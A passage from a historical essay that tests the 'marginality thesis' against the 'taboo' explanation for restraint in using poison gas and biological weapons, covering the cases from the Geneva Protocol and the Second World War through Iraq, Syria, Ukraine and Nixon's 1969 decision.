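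On the day of the subcommittee's report, the American delegate Elihu Root introduced a resolution against any use of gas in war, borrowing its language from the Versailles Treaty. It became Article V of a treaty on submarines and gas. According to Price and Tannenwald, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes would have settled for the ordinary limits if other governments had resisted strongly, but they did not. The delegates thought they were repeating an old rule that would not stop anyone from preparing for gas warfare. Sir Robert Borden of Canada said openly that nations with no intention of using gas would have to keep studying it. The treaty never took effect because France, which disliked its submarine rules, did not ratify it.

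Governments used the same wording three years later in the Geneva Protocol, which they signed on 17 June 1925 and which also covered bacteriological weapons. The United States again pushed for the ban, even though, according to an American document quoted in *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, it "would undoubtedly give up a material advantage if gas warfare were abolished". American industry could have produced more gas than any rival's, so the United States was proposing to give up something valuable, at least as measured by relative advantage.

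The Geneva Protocol did not require states to give up much, because it banned the use of gas but not its production or stockpiling. Many states, including Britain and France, also ratified it with reservations that freed them from the ban towards any state that broke it. The Protocol therefore worked as a promise not to use gas first.

The US Senate would not accept even this limited ban. In 1926 Senator David Reed argued that it would force Americans to blow up or bayonet a "savage race" when gas might only have blinded them for an hour. Veterans' organisations and the chemical industry agreed with him, and the United States did not ratify the Protocol until 1975. Japan signed it but did not ratify it until 1970, so neither of the two main enemies in the Pacific was a party to the treaty during the Second World War.

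### Britain considers gas twice

Britain had ratified the Protocol in 1930, and in September 1939 it exchanged assurances with Germany that neither would use gas first. But on 15 June 1940, less than two weeks after the evacuation from Dunkirk, the head of the British army, General Sir John Dill, proposed spraying mustard gas from aircraft on any German troops who landed in Britain, even if Germany had not used gas. He argued that men crowded on a beach would make a splendid target and that gas would probably be more effective there than high explosive.

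One of Dill's officers, Major-General Henderson, protested that using gas first would throw away a moral advantage and leave some people wondering "whether it really mattered which side won". Churchill, now prime minister, agreed with Dill and wrote on 30 June that Britain did not need to wait for the enemy to use gas first. The air force prepared to spray the beaches, but Germany never invaded.

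This episode supports Royse, who thought that rules of war fail once a state regards a weapon as vital. The army rated gas above the permitted alternative for one task, and the government was ready to break its promise in order to carry out that task. Henderson's protest is evidence of a taboo, but it did not determine the government's decision.

Churchill returned to the subject in July 1944, when German flying bombs were hitting London. In a minute of 6 July he asked the chiefs of staff for a cold-blooded calculation of whether using gas would benefit Britain. He dismissed moral objections as absurd, because everybody had used gas in the previous war, and compared the shift in attitudes to the change from long skirts to short ones. At the end of the month the staff answered that gas might bring a temporary advantage but would not be decisive. They expected Germany to reply with gas attacks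 on British cities, and thought the Nazi government could control its population more easily than the British government could. Churchill was not convinced, but said he could not fight "the parsons and the warriors at the same time".

The military planners thought gas would do some damage to Germany, but they expected the harm from retaliation to outweigh the benefit. Churchill's mention of parsons suggests that he also expected moral opposition, though the planners' objections alone gave him enough reason to drop the idea.

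### German restraint

Germany had the most dangerous gas of the Second World War. In 1936 a German chemist looking for insecticides discovered tabun, the first nerve agent, and German factories went on to make about 12,000 tons of it. The Allies had no equivalent and did not know tabun existed. Yet German forces did not use gas even against the Normandy landings in June 1944. General Omar Bradley, who commanded the American troops there, later wrote that a light sprinkling of persistent gas might have cost them their foothold on Omaha Beach.

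Price, who emphasises the taboo elsewhere, thinks fear of retaliation largely restrained Hitler. By 1944 Allied bombers could reach every German city, while the German air force could do little in return. German chemists also believed, wrongly, that the Allies probably had nerve agents too. And the German army still relied on hundreds of thousands of horses, which were hard to protect from gas.

Moral feeling is an unlikely explanation for Germany's restraint in using gas on the battlefield, since the same government was murdering people in gas chambers. In September 1944 the Hebrew Committee of National Liberation, a Jewish campaign group in the United States, asked the American Joint Chiefs of Staff to treat those murders as gas warfare. Moon's *Pressing at the Limits* describes how the committee wanted a public warning that the Allies would retaliate in kind against Germany unless the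 gassing stopped. The Allies never issued one. Their promise to retaliate protected armies and cities but in practice did not extend to prisoners.

### The Pacific islands

The American case matters most to critics of the thesis. The blog post *Re-examining the History of Chemical Warfare Part IV* reports that as late as 1938, the American army and navy's joint plan for war with Japan authorised the use of toxic agents from the start of hostilities. President Franklin Roosevelt, who detested gas, then ruled out first use and said so publicly in June 1943. In 1942 he had warned Japan that America would retaliate if Japan continued to use gas against China or any other ally, but he did not carry out the threat.

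Japanese soldiers defended the Pacific islands from caves and tunnels, where air circulates poorly and heavy gas collects. Brigadier General Alden Waitt called gas "the most promising of all weapons for overcoming cave defenses". He belonged to the Chemical Warfare Service and so had an interest in promoting gas, but his reasoning was sound, and attacking with the permitted methods brought heavy losses. American troops used flamethrowers, grenades and explosives to clear or seal the caves of Iwo Jima in February and March 1945, and almost 7,000 Americans died in the battle.

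Price and Tannenwald's claim that the United States faced no threat of retaliation in the Pacific is too simple. Retaliation against American cities was hardly possible, but America's allies were exposed. Japan could have used more gas on Chinese soldiers and civilians. Until the war against Germany ended in May 1945, an American gas attack in the Pacific could also have given Hitler a pretext to use gas in Europe.

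The best evidence comes from the last three months of the war. Roosevelt had died in April, Germany had surrendered in May, and heavy fighting continued on Okinawa until late June. On 29 May General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, suggested to the secretary of war that American forces make limited use of gas against the last pockets of resistance on the outlying islands. He argued that gas was no less humane than phosphorus and flamethrowers, and thought troops might drench an area with mustard gas and stand off. American officers also studied gas attacks in support of an invasion of Japan. The United States did not use gas, even though the army's most senior officer considered it useful and Japan could do little in return.

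Marshall's main worry was public opinion, which suggests that the taboo mattered. But the period was short. The government was also preparing the atomic bomb, and Japan surrendered in August, before any invasion. Price himself asks whether the United States would have turned to gas if the island fighting had dragged on another year or two, since President Truman did not seem to share Roosevelt's feelings. The case is good evidence that leaders sometimes held back from a weapon that would have helped them, but weaker evidence that they would have kept doing so however great the military disadvantage. No ratified treaty bound them, so the case is evidence of the force of a taboo and of one president's policy.

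### Ethiopia and China

Italy had ratified the Geneva Protocol without reservations, and Ethiopia joined in 1935. From that December, Italian aircraft dropped and sprayed mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and villagers, many of whom fought or fled barefoot and had no protection. Italian officials argued that Ethiopia was "not worthy of the rank of a civilized nation", not that gas was humane. The League of Nations imposed economic sanctions on Italy for the invasion but lifted them in July 1936, after Italy had won.

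Japan used irritant gases in China from 1937 and later used mustard gas and lewisite, a blistering agent containing arsenic. Chinese troops had few masks and almost no gas of their own. China complained to the League of Nations in 1938 without result.

Price and Tannenwald see such cases as evidence of a double standard. In their account, gas had become a mark of uncivilised conduct, so European powers found it harder to use on each other than on people they regarded as uncivilised. The diplomatic record offers some support. When gas was rumoured to be in use in the Spanish Civil War in 1936, Britain sent diplomats to investigate and warn of grave consequences, while governments mostly ignored the reports from China.

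A simpler explanation, however, is that the Ethiopians and Chinese could not retaliate in kind or protect themselves, so gas worked well against them at little risk to the attacker. Japan also had gas when it fought the Americans, yet it generally used it only against the Chinese. A theory based on net value predicts this pattern without any appeal to civilisation. The two explanations are hard to separate because the people whom the great powers called uncivilised usually also lacked gas masks.

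### Did the ban make gas less useful?

Historians of the Second World War usually give three reasons why the great powers did not use gas against each other: fear of retaliation, moral and legal opposition, and unprepared armies. Low military value is a fourth reason, and it partly overlaps with unpreparedness, because an army without enough shells, trained crews or protective clothing will not gain much from gas. Price and Tannenwald argue that the ban explains much of this unpreparedness.

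According to this argument, ministers in peacetime were reluctant to spend money on gas or to order offensive exercises with it because their governments had promised not to use it first. Officers who wanted a career avoided the gas services, and commanders planned campaigns without gas. Staff officers who advised against gas in wartime were therefore judging a neglected weapon, which might have been more useful with the same money and training as other weapons.

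*A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* draws on Frederic Brown, whose 1968 history of chemical warfare policy describes how armies failed to adopt gas as a normal weapon. It also cites a German account saying that international law was part of the reason gas had low priority in German allocations. The US Army's Chemical Corps published that account after the war, when defeated officials had some reason to mention their respect for law. The British experience in 1940 is better evidence. Churchill wanted to use gas on the beaches, but stocks were small, and he spent months pressing his ministries to increase production.

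In *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro instead attributes the unpreparedness mainly to organisational culture, meaning each army's settled beliefs about how to fight. Officers who believed in movement and attack disliked a weapon that contaminated ground and slowed everybody down, and many would have neglected it even without a treaty. Legro still gives the ban some role, but a smaller one. If he is right, the armies' dislike of gas explains both why they neglected it and why their governments found it easy to sign the Protocol.

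Price and Tannenwald make a similar argument about retaliation. They ask why fear of gas should have restrained leaders who were willing to risk firebombing and submarine attacks on their shipping, which could be just as horrible. They answer that decades of treaties and public argument had set gas apart from other weapons, so everybody would notice if a state used it. This is plausible, because any use of gas would have been unmistakable, while bombing escalated by small steps. On this account, the ban influenced events even if no general had moral qualms about gas.

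### The realist reply

Realists can answer that states prepare for outlawed methods of war when they expect those methods to bring victory. In 1936 the main naval powers, later joined by Germany, agreed that submarines must not sink merchant ships without first bringing the crew to safety. Germany broke the rule soon after war began, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of Pearl Harbor. Both navies had been able to build submarines and train crews because the rule restricted only how they used submarines. The Protocol likewise allowed armies to produce gas and train troops to use it, so the law cannot be the whole reason why they prepared so little.

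Article 171 of the Versailles Treaty forbade Germany to make or import either poison gas or tanks. Germany secretly tested both in the Soviet Union in the 1920s, but it put far more effort into tanks, which promised more. By 1940 it had ten armoured divisions, which led the defeat of France, but it was not ready for a large gas war. The comparison is imperfect because tanks remained legal and respectable for every other state, while the Geneva Protocol condemned gas for all.

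Meselson (1990) observes in *Chemical Weapons and Anti-Chemical Protection* that machine guns, tanks, aircraft and submarines were all first used on a large scale in the First World War and quickly became standard equipment. Gas did not, and armies used it in only a few of the roughly 200 wars after 1918. Mattox lists practical reasons great powers might have concluded that gas was more trouble than it was worth. It depends on the weather, it is dangerous to handle and difficult to supply, and soldiers can wear masks against it but not against high explosive. None of these drawbacks comes from a treaty, and most were already clear by 1918.

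Unpreparedness also became a weaker explanation as the war went on. The United States made about 146,000 tons of chemical agents between 1940 and 1945, more than all the armies combined had released in the First World War. Much of it was far from the front, and moving it would have taken scarce ships, but a government that wanted to use gas could have found the ships. By 1944 the great powers had large stocks, so peacetime neglect of gas cannot explain their restraint in the last two years of the war. Fear of retaliation explains most of the restraint between Germany and the Western Allies, and the taboo explains some of the American restraint towards Japan in the summer of 1945.

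The ban probably lowered the military value of gas, but that value was already modest against armies with good masks. The size of the effect depends on how much steady investment could have improved gas. Tabun suggests there was room for improvement, since a small German programme produced it and it was far deadlier than any agent from the previous war. The Protocol did not prevent this advance, even though Germany had been a party since 1929.

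## Poison gas since 1945

Since the Second World War, lethal gas has mostly been used against people who could neither protect themselves nor retaliate with gas. Egypt used it in Yemen in the 1960s, Iraq against Iran and Iraqi Kurds in the 1980s, and the Syrian government against rebel-held towns from 2012. The United States and the Soviet Union built up by far the largest stocks, never used them against each other, and agreed in the 1990s to destroy them. The best modern case for the marginality thesis combines Meselson's argument about gas masks with Devereaux's about mobile armies to explain this pattern.

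### Masks and mobile armies

Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, compares gas with the same weight of explosives. A well-fitted mask protects the eyes and lungs completely, and a modern suit, gloves and boots protect the rest of the body against every known agent. Soldiers have no comparable protection against blast, bullets or flame. Gas can cause as many casualties as explosives, or more, if the enemy is unprotected, but explosives do more damage to a protected enemy. Studies for the US Army in the 1960s reached the same conclusion. Gas also cannot destroy a tank or a gun.

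Gas can still help an army by forcing the enemy to put on protective equipment, which traps body heat. Wearing the full American outfit had about the same effect as a 10-degree Fahrenheit rise in air temperature, so in hot weather soldiers had to rest often or risk collapse. In exercises in cool and temperate weather, however, the equipment had little effect on whether trained units completed their missions. Meselson adds that whenever an army used gas after 1918, the victims had no masks at first. Almost every modern army has bought masks, but only a few have acquired gas.

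Devereaux's essay on ACOUP draws on the political scientist Stephen Biddle's idea of a "modern system", in which troops survive heavy firepower by hiding and dispersing, and attack by pinning the enemy down and moving around him. This requires long training, junior officers whom the government trusts to make decisions, and vehicles and radios for nearly everybody. Armies that lack any of these fall back on trenches and sieges, which Devereaux calls the static system. Doctrine and training determine which system an army uses, so an army with plenty of tanks can still be static, as Iraq's was in 1991.

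Gas is of little use when two modern armies fight. A mask and suit cost roughly $500 to $600 per soldier, which such an army can easily afford, and contaminated ground slows the attacker's own advance. A modern army fighting a static one could use gas effectively but doesn't need to. By Devereaux's figures, the American-led coalition of 1991 lost 292 soldiers in battle and killed more than 25,000 Iraqis, though estimates of the Iraqi dead vary widely. Gas adds most when two static armies fight, because their soldiers are badly protected and their other weapons are poor.

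As further evidence, Devereaux points out that the United States and Russia have refused to join the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions but have dismantled their chemical arsenals. He attributes the difference to effectiveness rather than morality, and predicts that the great powers would take up gas again if someone invented an agent that defeated protective equipment.

The comparison with landmines is weaker than it looks, because gas also carries the older and stronger stigma, so a taboo would also lead the same governments to give up gas first. Devereaux also overstates the evidence when he says that First World War casualty figures clearly favour high explosive. Meselson, on whom he relies for the argument about protection, found that gas and explosive shells caused casualties at about the same rate in 1917 and 1918. Clothing that kept out mustard gas was still scarce then.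 This does not undermine Devereaux's claim about well-equipped armies today, but it suggests that gas became marginal more gradually than he implies.

### Iraq's war with Iran

Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, expecting a quick victory, and within two years was defending its own territory. According to Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall (and Rise) of Chemical Weapons* (2018), Iraqi forces used gas extensively from 1983, first mustard and later nerve agents. Iran was attacking with masses of lightly armed volunteers, many without masks and some of them children, and the gas helped Iraq break up these assaults. Both countries were parties to the Geneva Protocol, so Iraq was breaking the treaty's ban on using gas.

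Between April and July 1988, Iraq's army used gas alongside heavy artillery and armour to recapture the Faw peninsula and most of the other ground it had lost. Iraqi missiles were also hitting Tehran, and many residents fled, partly because they feared the next ones would carry gas. Iran accepted a ceasefire in July.

The effect of gas on the war's outcome is disputed. Meselson judged that it was only minor. Iran's revolutionary government had executed or dismissed thousands of professional soldiers, and Iran had far fewer usable tanks, guns and aircraft than Iraq. Iran's defence spending fell by more than half between 1984 and 1987, while Iraq's held steady. Meselson cites a study by the Assembly of the Western European Union, a European defence body, which found that gas had slight tactical effects but further demoralised the Iranians.

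He also relied on the small number of gas casualties that Iran was then reporting, which he called a very small fraction of its total losses. Iran has since claimed that it treated 60,000 soldiers for exposure and that 30,000 still suffer from the effects. In 1991, American intelligence estimated about 50,000 gas casualties. These numbers are all uncertain. Iran had reasons to publicise its victims, but wartime counts missed people whose lungs or eyes failed years later. Total Iranian losses are uncertain too, but most estimates are several hundred thousand killed and wounded. If the later figures are roughly right, gas casualties were a modest but not negligible share of the total.

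The thesis depends more on what Iraqi commanders believed about gas than on what it achieved. They used it for five years and came to rely on it in their most important offensives, so they evidently thought it worth having. They also used it on civilians. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing up to 5,000 people and injuring perhaps 10,000. The United States, which was hostile to Iran, criticised Iraq only mildly, and American officials speculated in public that Iran might have been responsible. Iraq therefore broke the ban when gas became useful and faced few consequences, as the thesis predicts.

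### The convention of 1993

Governments began to sign the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, less than five years after that war. It bans possession as well as use, requires members to destroy their stocks, and allows inspectors to visit chemical plants and, at short notice, suspected weapons sites. It entered into force in 1997, and its members set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague to run the inspections.

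A ban on gas can still fit the marginality thesis, even though gas had just proved useful to Iraq, because the great powers' calculation differed from Iraq's. Iraq's example gave them a reason to worry about gas spreading to other regional powers, and the end of the Cold War made it easier for Washington and Moscow to accept inspections. On 1 June 1990 the American and Soviet presidents, George Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to cut their stocks to 5,000 tons each. On 13 May 1991, soon after American forces had helped to defeat a gas-armed Iraq in six weeks without using gas, Bush promised to give up the whole American stock and never to use gas, even in reply to a gas attack.

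The United States declared about 28,000 tons of chemical agents and Russia about 40,000. In giving up these weapons, both also gave up the option of retaliating in kind, which had been the main purpose of the American stockpile. *Good News on Chemical Weapons* (Erath 2023), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American group that favours disarmament, explains that the United States kept gas because its potential enemies had it, and had no plan to use it. A treaty that eliminated the enemies' stocks therefore removed most of the reason for the American one. Russia announced in 2017 that it had finished destroying its stock, and the United States destroyed its last chemical weapons on 7 July 2023.

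Some Americans thought this was a bad bargain. Rebarber (1994), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that the threat of retaliation in kind had kept gas off the battlefield in the Second World War and that the treaty would remove this protection. Syria and North Korea had indicated that they would not join. An enemy that still had gas would have little reason not to use it against American troops, and the United States would have to respond with conventional or nuclear weapons, so the treaty might make nuclear war more likely.

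The report also doubted that inspectors could catch cheats, since many of the chemicals have peaceful uses. It quoted a 1991 study for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency that found that detecting most kinds of cheating would be "highly unlikely if not impossible". Punishment was doubtful too, because the five permanent members of the UN Security Council could veto any measure against themselves.

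Meselson's evidence about heat partly supports the argument for retaliation, because if only one side has gas, only the other side has to fight in protective suits. But the United States could threaten such an enemy with much worse than gas, and its experience in 1991 suggested that it could win without retaliating with chemical weapons. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26.

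A realist can argue either that the great powers used the convention to discard a weapon they did not need or that they used it to deny a useful one to weaker states. Several facts support the second reading. Egypt has refused to sign, citing Israel's nuclear weapons, and Syria long regarded its gas as a deterrent against Israel. Such governments saw gas as "the poor man's atomic bomb", and a treaty that banned it but left nuclear weapons in place looked one-sided to them.

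The two readings are compatible, because a great power that gains little from gas benefits from a ban that hurts its weaker rivals more. But the alternative Rebarber proposed helps to show which motive was stronger. It was a treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 that would have allowed only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China to own chemical weapons. If the great powers had valued gas highly and wanted only to keep it from others, this would have suited them much better than the treaty they signed. They may have doubted that other states would accept it, but they had insisted on the same privilege for nuclear weapons, which they did value. Their willingness to disarm on equal terms suggests that they thought their own gas was worth little.

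Denial also fails to explain why so many weaker states joined the convention. Most of its 193 members never had gas and had more to fear from a neighbour's stock than to gain from having one. Iran, the main victim of gas attacks in the 1980s, joined in 1997.

Because the convention bans possession, it would be strong evidence against the thesis if the great powers had still wanted gas. By 1993 they mostly did not, so the treaty fails the first part of the three-part test, military usefulness. The taboo may have helped make the treaty popular and its terms strict, but the case for the taboo has to rest on other evidence.

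### Syria

Syria had not joined the convention when its civil war began in 2011. On 21 August 2013 government forces attacked suburbs of Damascus with the nerve agent sarin and killed more than 1,000 people. President Barack Obama, who had called the use of chemical weapons a "red line", threatened air strikes but put them off when Russia and the United States agreed on a plan for Syrian disarmament. Syria joined the convention that October, and by August 2014 its declared stocks had been removed. This is close to Devereaux's account of great powers enforcing a ban on a smaller state.

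The enforcement did not last. *Nowhere to Hide* (Schneider and Lütkefend 2019), the fullest study of the chemical attacks in Syria, examined 498 reports for the Global Public Policy Institute, a think tank in Berlin, and judged 336 of them credible or better. It attributed about 98 per cent of those attacks to the government and the rest to the Islamic State group. Around 90 per cent came after August 2013. An update, *The Syrian Regime's Approach to Chemical Warfare* (Schneider and Lütkefend 2020), raised the total to 349 out of 519 reports, with the last reported attack in May 2019.

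After 2013 the government relied mainly on chlorine, a common industrial chemical that the convention forbids only as a weapon. Chlorine is much less deadly than sarin. Medical workers and rescuers counted 188 direct deaths from it and more than 5,000 injuries. Schneider and Lütkefend think one advantage for the government was that attacks with few deaths were less likely to make international headlines. The ban and the threat of punishment therefore seem to have affected which gas the government used, though they did not stop it from using gas. Sarin attacks became rare, and after one in April 2017 the United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase.

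The government's choice of targets shows that it used chlorine for collective punishment. It hoped to make life in rebel areas so unbearable that civilians would flee or turn against the rebels. Between March and June 2015, rebels drove government forces out of most of Idlib province, in the north-west. Schneider and Lütkefend count 58 chlorine attacks during that campaign, only three of which hit areas that the two sides were contesting. While rebels besieged up to 150 loyalist fighters in a hospital near the town of Jisr al-Shughour, government helicopters gassed villages well behind the front instead of the besiegers.

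The strongest evidence that this worked comes from Douma, the last rebel-held town outside Damascus. On 7 April 2018 a chlorine attack there killed at least 43 people, and the town surrendered the next day. A member of one rebel group said that chemical weapons had decided the outcome in the government's favour. Residents had been sheltering in basements from the shelling, but chlorine is heavier than air and could reach them there. They also remembered the use of sarin in 2013, and fear of gas affected many more people than were exposed to it.

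Douma had already endured years of siege before the last gas attack. During the 2018 offensive, rescuers in the surrounding district counted 19 chlorine attacks and more than 23,000 other projectiles, and neighbouring towns had surrendered under the same bombardment. Nobody can say how long Douma would have held out without the last attack. A week later, American, British and French missiles hit Syrian government sites in retaliation, which the government evidently thought an acceptable consequence of using gas.

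Syria supports Devereaux's main point, because a weak army with crude weapons found gas worth using against people without protection. However, his account of static armies wearing each other down fits Syria only in part. He does mention terror against besieged civilians, but Schneider and Lütkefend's figures suggest that terror was the main purpose and that chlorine was too imprecise to support troops at the front. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* likewise argues that the attacks reaffirmed that chemicals are useful for control, terror and demoralisation. Any estimate of gas's military value that counts only its effects on soldiers will miss these uses.

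### Ukraine

The war in Ukraine since Russia's invasion in 2022 has been a harder test. The front has moved slowly for years, and soldiers on both sides live in trenches and dugouts. Both countries belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and both armies have gas masks.

The confirmed findings concern tear gas. The convention prohibits riot-control agents as a method of warfare but allows police to use them (OPCW 2025). This bans a weapon less lethal than a rifle, but armies have seldom used tear gas to spare lives. Meselson notes that American forces in Vietnam used an irritant called CS to make their ordinary weapons more effective against troops without masks. Western intelligence services say that Russia is doing much the same in Ukraine, driving soldiers out of their trenches with gas and then firing on them in the open.

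In November 2024 the OPCW (2024) reported that two laboratories had separately found CS in a grenade and a soil sample from a Ukrainian front-line trench. In February 2025 the OPCW (2025) reported more CS in grenades, soil and vegetation, and a third report that June covered seven samples that Ukraine had collected beside a dugout. The OPCW identified the chemical in these reports but did not say who had used it.

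Ukraine then investigated a September 2024 incident with the OPCW's help and blamed Russian troops. According to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026), this was the first investigation to link the use of CS to the Russian military. Russia's envoy to the OPCW said the findings relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. Vivdych's *Ukraine’s own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (2026) reports that the OPCW said Ukraine's handling of the evidence met its standards. On 25 November 2026, officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop, according to a Reuters report in Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use of riot* (2026).

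Ukraine says it has recorded about 14,000 such incidents since 2022, or roughly eight a day along the whole front, and that about 3,000 of them left soldiers needing medical attention. Nobody else has verified the total. However, the University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents* records that a Russian battalion commander, Vladislav Vodolazsky, said in May 2023 that he had dropped grenades containing chemical agents on Ukrainian soldiers.

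The evidence for the use of more toxic agents is weaker. In 2024 the US State Department accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, and some European governments have made similar accusations. Russia denies them, and in July 2026 it told the OPCW that it had found grenades containing chloropicrin in Ukrainian positions, according to *Россия представила ОЗХО новую информацию о нарушении Украиной Конвенции о химоружии* (2026) in the state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. The accusations against Russia rest on governments' own assessments, whereas the findings about CS come from OPCW-approved laboratories. No good evidence has emerged that either side has used nerve agents or mustard gas on the battlefield.

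### What Ukraine means for Devereaux's argument

Devereaux set non-lethal agents aside in his essay, so tear gas in Ukraine does not contradict it, but his reasoning should still apply. Explosives are bad at reaching men in a deep dugout, and an irritant can drive them out, so gas is useful for this task even to an army with plenty of shells and bombs, as Russia has. If the allegations are right, Russia used gas because it suited the task, not because other weapons were scarce.

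The absence of nerve agents and mustard gas fits his argument better, because both armies can protect themselves and explosives are plentiful. But other explanations fit equally well. Russia had declared its lethal stocks destroyed, and using such agents openly could have brought more Western help for Ukraine and embarrassed Russia's friends. Russia's denials suggest that its government thinks admitting even to tear gas would do it some harm. It would do harm only because other governments think chemical weapons are different, which is evidence that the taboo still has some effect.

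The war in Ukraine also shows that armies are hard to divide into modern and static. When a reader of the essay asked why neither side was using gas in such a static war, someone replied in the comments that two modern armies can fight each other to a standstill while still relying on cover, concealment and firepower. Another reader thought that Russia's poor training and distrust of junior officers explained its failures, which would put its army nearer the static type. Devereaux's theory predicts that modern armies will not use gas and that static ones might, so its prediction for Ukraine depends on how we classify the two armies. The theory needs a way to classify an army before anybody knows whether it has used gas.

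The version of the thesis about great powers expects them to enforce the ban, but Russia, the accused, is a great power that had formally given up gas. The basic claim fits the case rather better. If the allegations are right, Russia obeyed the ban on lethal agents, which would have gained it little against troops with masks, but broke the ban on tear gas, which helped it clear trenches.

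## Biological weapons

The United States and the Soviet Union kept their poison gas until the 1990s but agreed to give up biological weapons twenty years earlier. These weapons use living organisms, or the toxins they produce, to sicken or kill people, livestock or crops. The Geneva Protocol had banned their use but not their production. On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would never use them, would destroy its stocks and would limit its research to defence. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, banned its members from possessing them. It took effect in 1975 and was the first worldwide treaty to ban a whole class of weapon.

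The usual view is that biological weapons were easy to give up because diseases take days to appear, nobody can predict how far an attack will spread, and a country with hydrogen bombs does not need another way to kill the population of a city. On this view, Nixon gave up weapons his forces could not use, and the convention banned weapons nobody wanted. American government papers from 1969 support much of this account, but they also show that officials thought the weapons could do enormous harm.

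### What the trials showed

The American programme began during the Second World War. By 1945 its main laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had about 250 buildings and 3,400 staff. A plant in Arkansas produced weapons from 1954. In the 1950s the military worked on a weapon for possible wartime use against Soviet cities. The work culminated in a large series of field trials on animals at sea in the South Pacific in 1968.

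Meselson (2001), in *The Problem of Biological Weapons*, writes that by the time of Nixon's decision the programme's results had made clear that the United States could build biological weapons capable of killing people, livestock and crops over large areas, though with substantial uncertainty about how they would perform. The biological-weapons specialist Jonathan Tucker goes further in *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, where he says that the secret trials had demonstrated the weapons' power to kill on a mass scale.

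Animal trials could not show how these weapons would affect a human population. In April 1969 Meselson, who had advised the government on them since 1963, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that nobody could say whether one widely discussed type would work. In testimony published in *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*, he explained that human resistance to infection varies greatly and was poorly understood, so an attack meant to kill many people might kill very few, and one meant only to make people ill for a time might kill many.

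This sounds more doubtful than his 2001 account. He later told an interviewer that he had to remove secret material before the testimony was published, which may be one reason. But the two statements are compatible, because the trials could show that a weapon reached and infected animals over a wide area without showing how many people would die.

Officials in 1969 accepted both points. A top-secret summary for the National Security Council, the president's committee on foreign and defence policy, said that a small amount of biological agent could infect hundreds of square miles. It also called the weapons relatively uncontrollable, unreliable and cheap. Judged by the damage they can do, biological weapons are powerful, so the case for their low value depends on what the United States could gain by using them.

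### The review of 1969

The review began because of public criticism. American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and in March 1968 a nerve-gas test in Utah had apparently killed about 6,000 sheep. On 30 April 1969 the secretary of defense, Melvin Laird, asked for an immediate study of chemical and biological weapons because he expected the criticism to grow. Documents in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler 2001) show that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, agreed and ordered the study on 28 May.

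The civilian agencies reached similar conclusions. Nixon's science advisers had already recommended renouncing all offensive biological warfare and destroying the stocks, and on 22 October the president's chief science adviser, Lee DuBridge, urged Kissinger to follow that advice. Laird's civilian staff recommended keeping only defensive research. A State Department official advised the secretary of state, William Rogers, to support Laird's position.

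The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, were the exception. The October summary listed four choices: a full capability, a capability limited to weapons that make people ill without usually killing them, research for both attack and defence, or research for defence alone. According to the summary, no agency except possibly the Joint Chiefs supported any of the first three. Somebody wrote "except JCS" by hand beside the statement that all other agencies agreed with Laird's staff.

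Minutes from the Nixon Library (2019) show that a committee of officials then sent the study back for more work. It wanted a clearer line between offensive and defensive research and a decision on a British proposal for a treaty. When the full council met on 18 November, it mainly discussed chemical weapons, according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, an official guide to the papers. This suggests that biological weapons had become the easier question.

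The summary treated lethal biological weapons as a means of attacking whole populations rather than armies. In an all-out war with the Soviet Union, nuclear weapons would probably already have done that. Retaliating with biological weapons would also be slow, because the United States would have to notice the attack, deliver its own, and wait for people to fall ill. The summary concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility".

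According to the summary, weapons that made people ill without usually killing them might still help an attacker who used them first against an unprepared enemy that could not escalate, such as a third-world country. Gas had also been most useful against this kind of enemy. So the officials thought biological weapons had little value in the wars they considered most important, but might be useful in others.

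The summary does not explain why the Joint Chiefs disagreed. In a 2024 interview, Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, Meselson said they disliked the precedent of giving up anything and would have objected even to a ban on fly swatters. Meselson was their opponent, so his account may be unfair. Some officers thought the weapons would work. In 1964 a retired general who had run the programme said a biological attack could stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. The Chiefs' dissent makes the first part of the three-part test, whether armed forces rated the weapon useful, harder to answer than the usual reading suggests.

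The best evidence for the usual reading is what the United States kept. The same officials reviewed lethal gas under the same public pressure and found it useful for retaliation, so Nixon promised not to use gas first but kept a stock. They also found that tear gas was reducing American casualties in Vietnam, so he exempted it from his promise. The more useful the officials thought a weapon was, the less of it he gave up. The public may also have been less disgusted by the more useful weapons, but the administration kept using tear gas even though many governments considered this illegal.

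The weapons' low military value gave Nixon a reason to act, but the protests explain why he did so in 1969. The weapons had always been slow and unpredictable, yet the programme had gone fifteen years without a serious review. According to the summary, keeping a full capability would do unacceptable political damage, and that damage would have come largely from public disgust at the weapons. The military reasons did not depend on that disgust, so they are fair evidence for the marginality thesis.

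### Toxins

Nixon's announcement left open whether toxins counted as biological weapons. Organisms make toxins, but toxins do not multiply or spread from person to person, and chemists can make some of them artificially. The Joint Chiefs wanted to classify them as chemical so the army could keep them. Yet they thought only one of the toxins in the American programme, one that caused temporary illness, was worth further research.

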